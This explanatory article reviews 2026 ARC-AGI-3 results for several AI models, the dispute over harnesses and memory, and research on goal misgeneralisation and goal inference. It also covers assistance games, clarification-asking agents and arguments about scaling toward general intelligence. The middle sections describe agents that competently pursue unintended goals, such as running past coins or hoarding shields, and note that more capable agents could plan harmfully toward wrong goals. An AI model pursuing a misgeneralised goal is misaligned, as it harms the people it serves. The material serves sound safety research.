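At launch, ARC Prize Foundation reported scores for four leading commercial models: 0.50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, 0.40% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 0.20% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 0.10% for xAI's Grok 4.20.

A much simpler program, StochasticGoose, had scored 12.58% and completed 18 levels in a preview competition in 2025. It used a small neural network to predict which actions would change the picture, then tried those actions until some combination won by chance. The preview used three hidden games, so its scores are not directly comparable with those at launch, but the result shows that an agent can win some levels without first working out the goal. This is one reason ARC Prize counts actions as well as wins.

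ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines what went wrong in recordings of 160 attempts at the public games. The attempts were by two later models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 0.43% and 0.18% on the semi-private games. The researchers wrote a correct strategy for each game, had AI coding tools compare it with the model's written reasoning, and checked the findings by hand.

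Most often, a model identified what an action did but could not infer from this how to win the game. In cd82, for example, the player must turn a container and dip it in paint to copy the picture in the top left corner. By step 4, Opus had identified the key that turns the container, and by step 6 it had observed another key pour the paint. But it never inferred that it should use both keys to copy the picture, and it scored zero.

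In cn04, Opus found at step 23 that it could rotate a shape and then place it, which was the right method. It then tried to make whole shapes overlap, which was the wrong goal. According to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, it also started tracking a progress bar that did not exist, and by step 60 it was clicking to advance that bar. It again scored zero, although it knew how to make the moves the game required.

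The second kind of failure came from the models' knowledge of other games. GPT-5.5 thought that ls20 might be Breakout, in which a player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy bricks. The game was actually about key combinations, so the model wasted moves testing Breakout's goal. In other attempts, the models compared the games to Tetris, Frogger, Pong and Sokoban. Knowing other games can save time, but here a slight resemblance made the wrong goal seem likely.

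The researchers also found that a model sometimes won a level without learning how the game worked. Opus completed the first level of ka59 in 37 actions using the false theory that a click teleported its character. Its win fitted both this theory and the right one, just as a person who walks to the left end of a shelf may want the cup there or only the place where it stands. The second level, which required pushing objects and matching shapes, distinguished the two theories, but Opus kept the wrong one, tried to fill each target by clicking it, and never recovered.

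Opus tended to settle on one theory early and act on it, even when the theory was wrong. GPT-5.5 considered more theories, including some correct ones, but often failed to choose one and plan around it.

GPT-5.5 did not return its reasoning in the standard test, so ARC Prize ran it again in a mode that asked for more explanation. That may have led it to list more theories, which weakens the comparison. ARC Prize also doesn't report how many of the 160 attempts showed each kind of failure, so it is unclear how often the models got the goal wrong and how often they got the goal right but the controls wrong.

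### Six months of rising scores

Scores stayed low through the spring and then rose quickly. Alberto reports 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8, then 7.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in July. Later that month, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. It finished five games that no model had finished before, four of them at or above the human level. In some games it translated the layout into algebra and wrote equations for reflections, which ARC Prize had not seen a model do.

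Five days after Opus 5's score appeared, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when researchers changed how the model kept its memory between actions. This score isn't directly comparable with Opus 5's, which came from the harder semi-private games, although some coverage described it as beating Opus 5.

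In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard test and 99.9% with OpenAI's memory features, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The table lists the year's main results.

| Model | Games | Standard test | With the provider's memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Semi-private | 0.50% | |
| GPT-5.5 | Semi-private | 0.43% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Semi-private | 7.8% | |
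| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Semi-private | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | Semi-private | 62.7% | 99.9% |

Astra's notes were unusually compact. In s5i5, a game with coloured parts that extend and retract, Astra recorded each part's length, the position of the button that controlled it, and the order in which to change the parts. Astra could use these notes as a small model of the game to plan several moves ahead.

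With the memory features and the highest reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people even when they won, but found that once the leading models understand a game, they play it about as efficiently as people do.

Astra's advantage in actions does not mean that it works out goals twice as well as a person. People received a bonus for each game they finished and nothing for saving actions. Pressing a key to see what happens takes a second, so a person in a hurry has good reason to try things instead of thinking them through. A model can write thousands of words while deciding on one move, and only the move counts as an action. People were also much cheaper, at about $13 per attempt before bonuses, compared with about $340 per game for Astra's run at 99.9%.

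Strands Agents, which makes software for building AI agents, claims a score of 99.95% for a system it designed, but ARC Prize does not normally check scores that developers submit for custom systems. By the end of November, models newer than Astra were available, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon. Both appear in IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese technology site's weekly ranking based on people's votes, but ARC-AGI-3 scores for these newer models do not seem to be available.

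ARC Prize 2026, the foundation's public competition, has a separate set of games and requires prizewinners to publish their code. ARC Prize announced that the company Tufa Labs won the first milestone prize, for the best entry up to the end of June. Its entry, The Duck, uses a small open language model that writes and runs Python code to examine the game and choose actions. The first eligible entry to score 100% would win $700,000, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition*. ARC Prize is scheduled to announce the results on 4 December 2026.

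### How much help may a model have?

Astra's two scores differ because of the harness, the software that passes a model its observations, keeps its memory and carries out its actions. At launch, ARC Prize Foundation decided to use the same minimal harness, without tools, for every model's official score. It argued that a future general intelligence should not need help designed for a particular task, and that a score obtained with a special harness partly reflects the skill of the people who wrote the harness.

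The foundation hired researchers to build general harnesses around three public games, then tested the harnesses on the other public games. A harness from Duke University let the model search its history by running code. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on a version of tr87 from 0.0% to 97.1%, but on bp35 the model scored 0.0% with or without it. The foundation concluded that models could read the screen well enough, but that success with a special harness did not carry over to new games.

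Those two examples only weakly support the second conclusion. Tr87 was not one of the three games the researchers had worked with, so the harness helped with at least one new game. Bp35 was also among the hardest games for people to finish, although most people got through at least six of its nine levels. The foundation's concern is easier to justify when a designer has seen the games. To demonstrate the problem, the foundation published a program that scores 100% on all the public games by replaying what people did.

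OpenAI objected that the standard software discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its earlier moves and the short notes in its replies, but not the thinking behind them. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the software also deleted the oldest part. A frame has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the record could hold only about 42 frames. The sixth level of the game vc33 takes about 50 actions, so the software could delete the start of a level before the model finished it.

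OpenAI made two changes: it kept the model's private reasoning, and it summarised old material instead of deleting it, which is called compaction. Neither gives the model any information about the games, and OpenAI already uses both in its own products. With both changes, the score on the public games almost tripled and the model wrote a sixth as much text.

François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, largely accepted the argument. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark but considered general settings fair if every customer can use them. He acknowledged that companies would then use different settings, and thought this was acceptable if they clearly report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes scores from both set-ups.

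ARC Prize tested Astra at six reasoning settings, from no private reasoning to the maximum, and the scores help show what the memory features do.

| Private reasoning | Standard test | With memory features |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Very high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With memory features, the amount of reasoning hardly matters. In the standard test, a little private reasoning was worse than none, possibly because a model with no private reasoning thinks in its visible reply, which the software keeps, while a model with a little private reasoning loses most of its thinking. ARC Prize has not tested this explanation, but it would fit OpenAI's account.

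The standard test is still useful for comparing models under equal conditions. Its prompt states that the model's whole reply will carry over to the next turn, so the model can write down anything it may need later, and a good agent should be able to choose what is worth keeping. But testing with the memory features is fairer when the question is only whether a model can discover a goal. A person who guesses the goal on the tenth move normally still remembers it on the eleventh, and nobody in the human study had to write it down.

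In the PRO-LONG set-up, Astra could also write and run its own programs. In tu93, a maze with guards, it wrote one program to find routes, another to handle combat and a third to predict where patrols would go. People in the human study had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its software.

### Did the models discover the goals?

Astra's results with memory features are strong evidence that an agent can find the goal on its own. Random play almost never wins the later levels, and a blind search would use too many actions to score well. Astra finished nearly every level with about half as many actions as people, so it must usually have been working towards the right win condition. However, the games help agents find the goal more than the phrase "no instructions" suggests.

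The prompt includes "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." The human testers received the same information. After each action, the model also receives its current level, which shows when it has won. ARC Prize Foundation describes goal-setting as choosing what to aim for from the agent's "own intrinsic drive" and cues in the environment. But in these games the agent is told to win, and it has to work out which state of the game counts as winning.

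Winning the easy first level then gives the agent an example. It has seen a successful final state and the actions that led there, much as the robot in the work by Xie, Singh and colleagues received images of a finished task. From then on, the agent is partly generalising from its own success. This leaves it better placed than an agent with no example, though Opus's attempt at ka59 shows that such generalising can go wrong.

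The designers also wanted players to succeed. They built the first level to teach, and they watched recordings of people who got stuck to look for unclear rules. They revised or left out games that too few people could finish. They resemble the helpful teacher who chooses demonstrations so that a learner needs fewer of them. An agent in an office or a laboratory may not get a first task designed to make the second one clear. ARC Prize acknowledges that its games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike much of the real world.

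The score also combines goal discovery with exploring, working out how the game responds, and planning. An agent gets zero if it knows the goal but can't control its character, or if it controls the character perfectly but pursues the wrong goal. A near-perfect score requires all four abilities, but a score of 30.2% is much harder to interpret. The rise from 7.8% might have come from better planning alone. Recordings such as that of cn04 reveal more about goals, but somebody has to read them one by one.

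It is harder to establish what the models practised on. The ARC Prize Foundation says its official scores should come from systems not specially prepared for ARC-AGI-3, but it cannot inspect the training of a closed model. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the games' format became public and has not explained the jump in the model's score. Anthropic could have trained it on many similar games without seeing the private ones.

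As with the earlier ARC puzzles, such practice would let a model do much of its learning in advance. For example, if most such games were won by covering every outline, a model that had learned this could usually act on that guess straight away. It would then score better because it had learned what designers of such games tend to want. People who have played many video games have this advantage too, and ARC Prize did not exclude them.

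Guanghan Ning, who created a private test of interactive puzzle games called Witness, found that Opus 5 scored 43.4 on it, about the same as Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Anthropic's own Fable 5. Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 by much less than it did on ARC-AGI-3. In a puzzle with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8.

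Opus 5 had seen no results of its own actions before its first move, so it must have inferred those rules from the opening screen and what it already knew. Ning thinks the pattern fits training on games of this type, although nobody can tell from the test what data Anthropic used. ARC Prize attributes Opus 5's gains to better logical reasoning. Both explanations could be true, because practice on similar games may improve a model's reasoning as well as its first guesses.

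The same uncertainty applies to Astra, which came out more than five months after the format became public. It scored nearly perfectly on games that ARC Prize had not published, so it probably did not just memorise the public ones. But people outside OpenAI don't know how many similar games it was trained on, so they can't tell how much of its skill at finding goals would carry over to a different kind of environment.

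## When does a system infer the wrong goal from correct examples?

An agent can win the first level of an ARC-AGI-3 game while pursuing the wrong goal, because an easy level often fits several theories of what the goal is. This kind of error is called goal misgeneralisation, in which a system stays competent in a new situation but pursues an unintended goal that also fitted its training. For example, a robot that carefully brings a book to someone who wanted a cup has the skill but the wrong goal, whereas a robot that drops every mug lacks the skill.

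### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known case comes from CoinRun, a platform game in which the player starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on computer-generated levels in which the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then moved the coin to random places. The agents still dodged the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, but they generally ignored the coin.

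An agent that runs to the end of a level will still touch many coins by accident. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper that repeated the test, reports that a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, while a baseline that ignored the coin got it in 55.50%. The paper suggests that the small difference may come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding hazards. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) found that their own agent scored nearly the same when the coin was invisible. A success rate of 59% is therefore almost no evidence that the agent was pursuing the coin.

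Langosco and colleagues also looked at what the agent had learned instead. Their agents combine an actor, which chooses actions, with a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow. The critic gave high values to images of the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there. When the researchers made the end wall passable, the actor ran through it all 114 times it got there, although the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. The actor had apparently learned to move right, and the critic to value reaching the wall. Inspecting the critic alone would therefore have been a misleading way to predict where the agent would go.

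Langosco and colleagues found that results improved greatly when the coin's position was random in just 2% of training levels, or about 2,000 of the 100,000 levels they normally used. More variation helped further. In the replication by Shah and colleagues, agents trained with the coin's position varied within only the last fifth of the level could find coins anywhere, including places where they had never seen one.

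This fix was easy because the researchers already knew which two goals to separate. In another of their tests, an agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze. It then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, and it went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Nothing in its training indicated whether colour or shape mattered, and a designer who hadn't thought of that question would not have varied either one.

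### "What's 6?"

A language model can make the same error from examples in a prompt. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, ten solved exercises in evaluating expressions such as j + o − 6. Each had exactly two unknown letters and showed the computer requesting both values before giving the answer. Gopher then handled expressions with one or three unknowns well. But for 6 + 2, which has none, it generated the question "What's 6?" before the answer, although the prompt included an instruction to give the value once all the variables were known.

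Two goals fit the ten examples: ask for every unknown value, or ask at least one question before answering. A hundred more exercises with two unknowns would still fit both, but an exercise with no unknowns, answered without a question, would fit only the first. Gopher is an old model, and current ones would probably not ask this question. But the same ambiguity arises for them whenever all the examples in a prompt share a feature that the user didn't mean to require.

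### Why does the wrong goal win?

Ambiguous training makes the error possible, but an agent could still learn the intended goal by chance. Langosco and colleagues expect an agent to learn the wrong goal when that goal is easier to learn, for instance because it depends on simpler features or because the agent makes progress towards it more often. In one of their games, agents earned points for opening chests with keys, and they trained where chests were plentiful and keys scarce. When tested with twice as many keys as chests, they went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though they needed only half of them.

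An agent can learn the wrong goal even when its training rewards distinguish that goal from the right one. Shah and colleagues trained agents to collect apples in a grid with monsters, where shields gave protection but no points. Agents trained on 25-step games nearly always had monsters around. In 200-step games, these agents kept collecting shields at the expense of apples after the monsters were gone. The short games had rewarded only apples, but overvaluing shields had done little to lower the agents' scores. Agents trained on 100-step games experienced the stage without monsters and did not make this mistake.

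*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes a remedy based on this point. Suppose the coin is away from the end in one training level out of 1,000, and an agent misses it there by running to the end. Its average score drops by only 0.01 points out of 10, so training that maximises the average barely corrects the mistake. Regret is the best possible score in a level minus the agent's score. The agent's regret in that level is the full 10 points, so training that minimises the largest regret has to correct the mistake.

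The paper proves that goal misgeneralisation can occur when training approximately maximises average reward, but not when it approximately minimises the largest regret. In grid worlds, existing regret-based methods were more robust than random variation of the levels, though they did not always find the policy they were designed to find. These methods also need a level generator that can produce at least one level where the intended goal and the wrong one lead to different behaviour.

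More capable agents do not necessarily make fewer errors of this kind. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that an agent with a biased idea of reward may do more harm if it gets better at predicting the world, because it then plans more competently towards the wrong goal. Researchers also cannot reliably predict which goal an agent will learn. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies this prediction problem in agents from over 100 training procedures, each in more than 250 unfamiliar environments. It says that comparatively little is known about how a sequence of training stages affects an agent's behaviour in such environments.

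### When more examples make things worse

In CoinRun the reward was correct, and the agent could have learned the right goal. A learner that watches people can also infer the wrong goal because it misjudges their skill or beliefs, or because it is unable to consider their real goal. The table applies Bayes' rule to a small example of each problem.

The first two examples again use the person who wants the cup, with the same likelihoods as before. In the first, the cup always stands at the left end of the shelf. In the second, someone has moved it without telling the person. In the third, the person is walking to a window, but the learner considers only the cup and the book as possible goals. Each step has a likelihood of 0.1 if the goal is the cup and 0.2 if it is the book.

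| Source of error | Wrong goal | Its probability at the start | After two steps | After four steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The examples fit both goals | Left end of the shelf | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| The learner assumes the person knows where the cup is | Left end of the shelf | 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.998 |
| The true goal is not a candidate | Book | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.94 |

More examples don't help a learner choose between two goals if every example fits both. Shah and colleagues describe an assistant that learns to book flights from two of a user's past choices. Both times she took the only non-stop flight, although it was at night. Weights of −1 for each unit of cost, −5 for each stop and −3 for flying at night predict both choices. So do weights of +1, −5 and +2, which imply that she likes expensive night flights. An assistant with the second set might book the worst flight on the next list.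 A single choice between a cheap daytime flight and an expensive night flight, both non-stop, would show that the second set is wrong.

If the learner misjudges the demonstrator, further examples of the same kind can make it more confident in the wrong answer. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that learned to follow a training partner that always visited coloured spheres in the right order. When the researchers substituted a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed that one too and did far worse than if it had moved at random. It could observe the penalty it received at each wrong sphere, but nothing in its training had required it to stop following a partner.

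### Finding out what the demonstrator believes

A person may also be competent but mistaken about how things work. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) describes how to infer goals and beliefs together, but simplifies the calculation by assuming that the person being watched knows the true state of the world, which rules out false beliefs.

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, deal with false beliefs about what actions do. They assume that a person chooses actions by the noisy-rational rule, with values that depend on where the person expects each action to lead:

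Q(s, a) = Σ T̂(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

T̂ is the person's own idea of the transition probabilities, which may differ from the real ones. If both the reward R and T̂ are unknown, many pairs explain the same actions. Reddy and colleagues therefore first infer T̂ from the person's actions in tasks with known rewards. They can then hold T̂ fixed and infer R in a new task.

One known task is too few, because the learner could explain anything the person did there by supposing that the person expects every action to lead straight to the target. Several tasks with different targets rule out that explanation. In a simulated grid world where the demonstrator misunderstood the controls, standard IRL learned the wrong rewards, but the two-stage method recovered accurate ones. A method that estimated rewards and beliefs together did better than chance but much worse than the two-stage method.

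Reddy and colleagues also tested 12 people on Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. Players often crashed, apparently because they underestimated gravity. According to the method, their actions would have made more sense in a slower version of the game. A program then used that version to infer what each player expected a key press to do, and chose the action whose result in the real game would be closest to that. The players' success rate rose significantly with this help. Their agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

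Nobody knows what the players believed, so there is no direct way to check the inferred beliefs. The help also slowed the spacecraft by 30% on average, which may itself have made landing easier. The simulated results are better evidence that correcting for beliefs improves the inferred goal. They also show that the correction requires someone to supply demonstrations whose goal is already known.

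### When the true goal is missing

A learner whose features cover only the colour of fruit can never learn that someone prefers ripe fruit. Similarly, the flight assistant's features cover only cost, stops and night flights, so it would not learn that the user avoids a certain airport, however many past choices it was given.

The learner can at least detect a problem if it checks how well its most probable goal predicts the behaviour, as well as comparing that goal with the others. In the table's third example, the book reaches a probability of 0.94 after four steps, but each step had a likelihood of only 0.2 under that goal. Someone who wanted the book would mostly take steps with a much higher likelihood. A persistently poor fit is a reason to stop and look for other goals, but it doesn't show which goal to add, and the person may instead be clumsy or mistaken.

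### Keeping several goals in play

A learner can act without settling on one goal. Shah and colleagues suggest keeping all the explanations that fit the training data and deferring to a person when those explanations conflict. They warn that the learner will be too cautious if it acts only when all the explanations match, and that its behavior will depend heavily on the prior if it averages over them.

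How sure the learner should be before acting depends on the stakes. Suppose bringing the right object is worth 1, bringing the wrong one is worth −1, and asking a question subtracts 0.1 but always reveals the answer. If the leading goal has probability p, acting at once is worth p − (1 − p) on average and asking first is worth 0.9, so the learner should ask unless p is above 0.95. If a mistake is worth −10 instead, because it breaks something, the threshold rises to about 0.99.

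Netanyahu, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Generalizable Spatial Goal Representations via Graph-based Active Reward Learning*, built GEM, a system that asks such questions. GEM is given one demonstration of someone arranging shapes on a screen. If a triangle ends up between a circle and a square, the person may have wanted it to the right of the circle, close to the square, or both. GEM first treats the relation between every pair of shapes as relevant. It then proposes a looser goal, for example one in which the square is irrelevant, or one in which the distance between the triangle and the circle matters but the direction does not.

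To test a proposal, GEM looks for an arrangement s that maximises

R_new(s) − λR_old(s)

where R_new is the reward under the proposed goal, R_old is the reward under the current one, and λ sets how strongly to penalise arrangements that the current goal also favours. This picks an arrangement on which the two goals disagree. GEM shows it to the person and asks whether it is acceptable. After a yes it adopts the new goal, and after a no it keeps the old one.

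Three shapes form three pairs. If distance, direction, both or neither can matter for each pair, there are 4³ = 64 possible goals, and six ideal yes-or-no questions could identify the right one. GEM needs more because it tests one proposal at a time and must also learn the rewards.

On eight tasks with simulated answers, the rewards learned from the demonstration alone failed in new layouts, and GEM's questions improved them greatly. A version that asked random questions did not learn rewards that worked in new layouts, so the choice of questions was important. On a ninth task, three people each answered 30 questions, taking about a minute per question. GEM correctly found that only two circles mattered and that their direction from each other did not. It also did much better than ReQueST, an earlier questioning method.

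The test of GEM with human answers was small, with three people and one task. GEM also shares the problem of missing goals, because it can only describe relations between pairs. It could not express "put these three in a straight line, at any angle", so no sequence of answers would lead it to infer that goal.

### Helping someone whose goal is unknown

GEM has a separate period for questions. In everyday help, the assistant has to act while it is still finding out what the person wants. An assistance game describes this situation mathematically. A person and an assistant act in the same environment, and both try to maximise the expected sum of

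γᵗ R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

over all time steps t. Here a_H is the person's action, a_R is the assistant's, and θ stands for the goal. Only the person knows θ, so the assistant has to work from what has happened so far. Because the assistant's reward depends on the real goal, it gains nothing by merely appearing helpful. It does gain from an action that reveals the goal, if that leads to better help later.

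Researchers had solved such games only with about 20 possible goals or fewer. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) used a task based on Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The assistant helps a person build a house in a space of 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, but only the person can see the blueprint. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns 1 point, and each wrong one loses 1. To maximize immediate reward, the assistant should therefore place a block only if it estimates that the block is more than 50% likely to be correct.

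When the assistant was trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong, so it learned to build little or nothing. Even the best version built only 7% of the house. AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from acting on it. A neural network predicts which block belongs at each position and what the person will do next, and a search procedure uses those predictions to plan. AssistanceZero built 27% of the house in the same test.

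Laidlaw and colleagues then compared it with two assistants modelled on how companies train language models. One learned to predict builders' actions, much as a language model learns to predict text. The other had further training to imitate a human assistant. The table gives results with a simulated builder.

| Assistant | Builder's actions | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|
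| None | 245 | |
| Prediction only | 240 | 2.3% |
| Prediction and imitation | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26.0% |

Sixteen people also built houses with different assistants, without knowing which one they were using. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the imitation-trained assistant's at 1.7 and an expert human's at 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several of its useful behaviors came from treating people's actions as evidence of their goal. For example, when it had built the walls too high and the person broke a block or two, it removed the rest of the extra blocks.

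The comparison with language-model training is rough. The imitation data came from nine building sessions, and the researchers did not test reinforcement learning from human feedback, which companies commonly use as a further step. The inference was also easier than the figure of 10⁴⁰⁰ suggests, because the houses came from a collection that people had built. The assistant could learn what houses usually look like and dig a foundation before it knew much about a particular one.

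The project also suggests that assistants do worse when their training assumes the wrong level of human skill. Laidlaw and colleagues trained assistants with eight different simulated builders. Two of the builders simply pursued the reward as well as they could and completed at least 96% of a house in five minutes, compared with 42% for real people. Assistants trained with those two did worst when paired with other builders. The best assistants were trained with builders that combined planning with imitation of recorded human play.

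### Do language-model agents ask?

Unlike AssistanceZero, an agent based on a language model can ask the user questions in words. Asking is most valuable before an irreversible step, such as deleting files. But *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) describes the ability to ask for clarification as underdeveloped, because developers train language models mainly to answer questions and much less to recognise when they need more information to answer.

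*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) reports that models often commit to one reading of an incomplete request and give a confident wrong answer. In the paper's experiments, models told to ask for clarification either asked about every request, including clear ones, or asked questions too vague to obtain the missing information.

Li and colleagues use reinforcement learning to teach the two skills separately. One reward depends on whether the request really was ambiguous, and so teaches when to ask. The other measures how much the user's reply helps:

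gain = log P(correct answer | request, reply) − log P(correct answer | request)

If a reply raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.1 to 0.8, the gain is log 8, or about 2.1. If the question was so vague that the reply leaves the probability at 0.1, the gain is zero. The method needs training requests that come with correct answers and labels for ambiguity, so agents learn about ambiguities that somebody has already spotted.

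On longer tasks, when and how often an agent asks questions also matter. *LHAW* (2026) takes tasks with complete instructions, removes some of the information, and gives the agent a tool for questioning a simulated user who has the original text. It records the share of attempts in which the agent asks, the average number of questions, and the improvement per question. For example, if two questions raise an agent's success rate from 40% to 60%, the improvement is 10 percentage points per question.

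*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) reports that LHAW contains 285 such tasks and that models' strategies for asking on them differ widely. A single average rate of asking would therefore describe few of the models. The paper also cites a growing body of work which finds that missing information lowers agents' performance and that a chance to ask recovers only part of the loss. Another test it describes, HiL-Bench, deducts points both for unnecessary questions and for failing to consult a person when the agent should. Without the first penalty, an agent could do well by asking about everything, as Gopher did with the number 6.

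An agent's behaviour may also depend on its harness, so *AM-Bench* (2026) compares combinations of models and harnesses on incomplete versions of existing agent tasks. Both AM-Bench and LHAW create ambiguity by removing or altering information in complete tasks, which gives the researchers a known correct answer to measure against. But real users often leave out a detail because they have not decided on it, and the agent then has to ask a question that helps them choose.

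## What does this mean for the claim that scaled learning leads to general intelligence?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can handle almost any intellectual task as well as a person. Many AI researchers expect it to come mainly from learning methods that keep improving with more data and computing power. Goal inference is a hard test for this view because the standard methods start from a goal that someone else has chosen.

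### Three versions of the claim

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) presents the boldest version of this claim. It hypothesises that an agent can develop every ability associated with intelligence by maximising a single reward in a complex enough environment. The reward can be trivial, such as 1 point for each round pebble the agent collects. To collect as many as possible, the agent would have to recognise pebbles, learn how tides move them, persuade people to help, and perhaps start a company.

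On this account, an agent learns to infer goals, as with other abilities, because doing so increases its reward. An agent that can predict what people want will find it easier to get their help. Silver and colleagues also expect agents to learn by watching others, even when the agents see only part of what someone does and have to guess the goal, perhaps in hindsight. They conjecture that powerful reinforcement learning agents would develop these abilities in practice, but they give no guarantee about how much experience this would take.

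Silver and Sutton, two of the same authors, later made a more practical case. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) argues that AI trained on human data is approaching a limit, and that agents should learn mainly from the results of their own actions. One of its examples is AlphaProof, a theorem-proving program that began with about 100,000 formal proofs and then generated 100 million more by trial and error.

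The third version relies on pretraining. Larger models trained on more text kept getting better at tasks nobody had trained them for, and the GPT-3 paper found that larger models made better use of the examples in a prompt. Supporters of this version often cite Sutton's 2019 essay on the "bitter lesson". The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* summarises the lesson as being that the biggest advances have come from large amounts of computing power and little built-in knowledge, rather than from human insight.

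These versions conflict. Silver and colleagues say that past data can only help solve problems whose solutions are already largely in the data. A large set of recordings of squirrels gathering nuts, for instance, would not show how to build a nut harvester. A result that supports learning from experience may therefore count against the view that pretraining is enough.

### A fast learner that was given the score

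For years, critics could point out that reinforcement learning needed far more practice than people do. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) calculates that the usual 200 million frames of training on Atari video games equal 38.5 days of continuous play, and that one leading method used 100 billion frames, or 52.7 years.

*Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes EfficientZero, which learned each game from about two hours of play. Its scores averaged 194.3% of human performance, with a median of 109.0%. DQN, an earlier system, averaged 220% with a median of 96%, but used 500 times as much data.

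EfficientZero learns a model of the game and uses it to search ahead. During training, it learns to predict the next state, the reward, the moves its search favors, and the total reward still to come. Predicting the next state gives it much more to learn from than the score alone, and Ye and colleagues found this critical when data are scarce. But the other three predictions all depend on the reward, which the game provides as a number throughout training. EfficientZero therefore learned quickly how to score points, but it didn't have to infer that scoring points was the goal.

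Brenden Lake and colleagues illustrated the difference with the Atari game Frostbite in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017). A person who has learned to play can immediately aim for the lowest possible score instead, or try to beat a friend by only a few points. With either goal, the game works as before, so EfficientZero's predictions of the next state would still be useful. But its reward predictions would be wrong, and someone would have to supply a new reward and retrain it.

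### The objection from goal inference

Several critics have made parts of the following argument:

1. A generally intelligent agent can work out the goal of a new task from little evidence.
2. Reinforcement learning starts from a reward, so somebody has already chosen the goal.
3. More data and computing power make an agent better at pursuing its goal, but not at finding the goal of a new task.

If all three are true, scaling up reinforcement learning will not lead to general intelligence. Each of them is open to doubt.

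### Is finding goals part of intelligence?

One well-known definition does not mention finding goals. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter measure an agent π by

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

where Σ adds over all computable environments μ. V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in environment μ. K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simpler environments count for more. If one environment takes ten more bits to describe than another, it has about a thousandth of the weight.

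The environment supplies the reward, as it does for EfficientZero. The agent has to discover which actions earn reward, but it never has to judge whether an outcome is a success. It can also learn slowly and still earn most of the reward. If an environment spreads its reward evenly over a million steps, an agent that spends the first 10,000 steps working out how to earn any loses only 1% of the total.

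Slow learning counts against a system much more under Chollet's definition of intelligence. As ARC Prize Foundation restates it, his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* treats intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, rather than how skilled it already is. Comparisons between systems also have to account for what each one knew beforehand. DQN and EfficientZero became about equally good at Atari games, but by this standard EfficientZero was far more intelligent because it needed much less practice.

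This definition doesn't require an agent to find its own goals either, since one could measure how efficiently it learns to pursue a given goal. ARC Prize Foundation added that requirement in ARC-AGI-3, which lists goal-setting as one of four components of intelligence in agents. The foundation also normally stops an agent that uses more than five times as many actions as the median person on a level. If the median person takes 50 actions, the limit is 250, whereas EfficientZero takes about 100,000 actions in its two hours of play.

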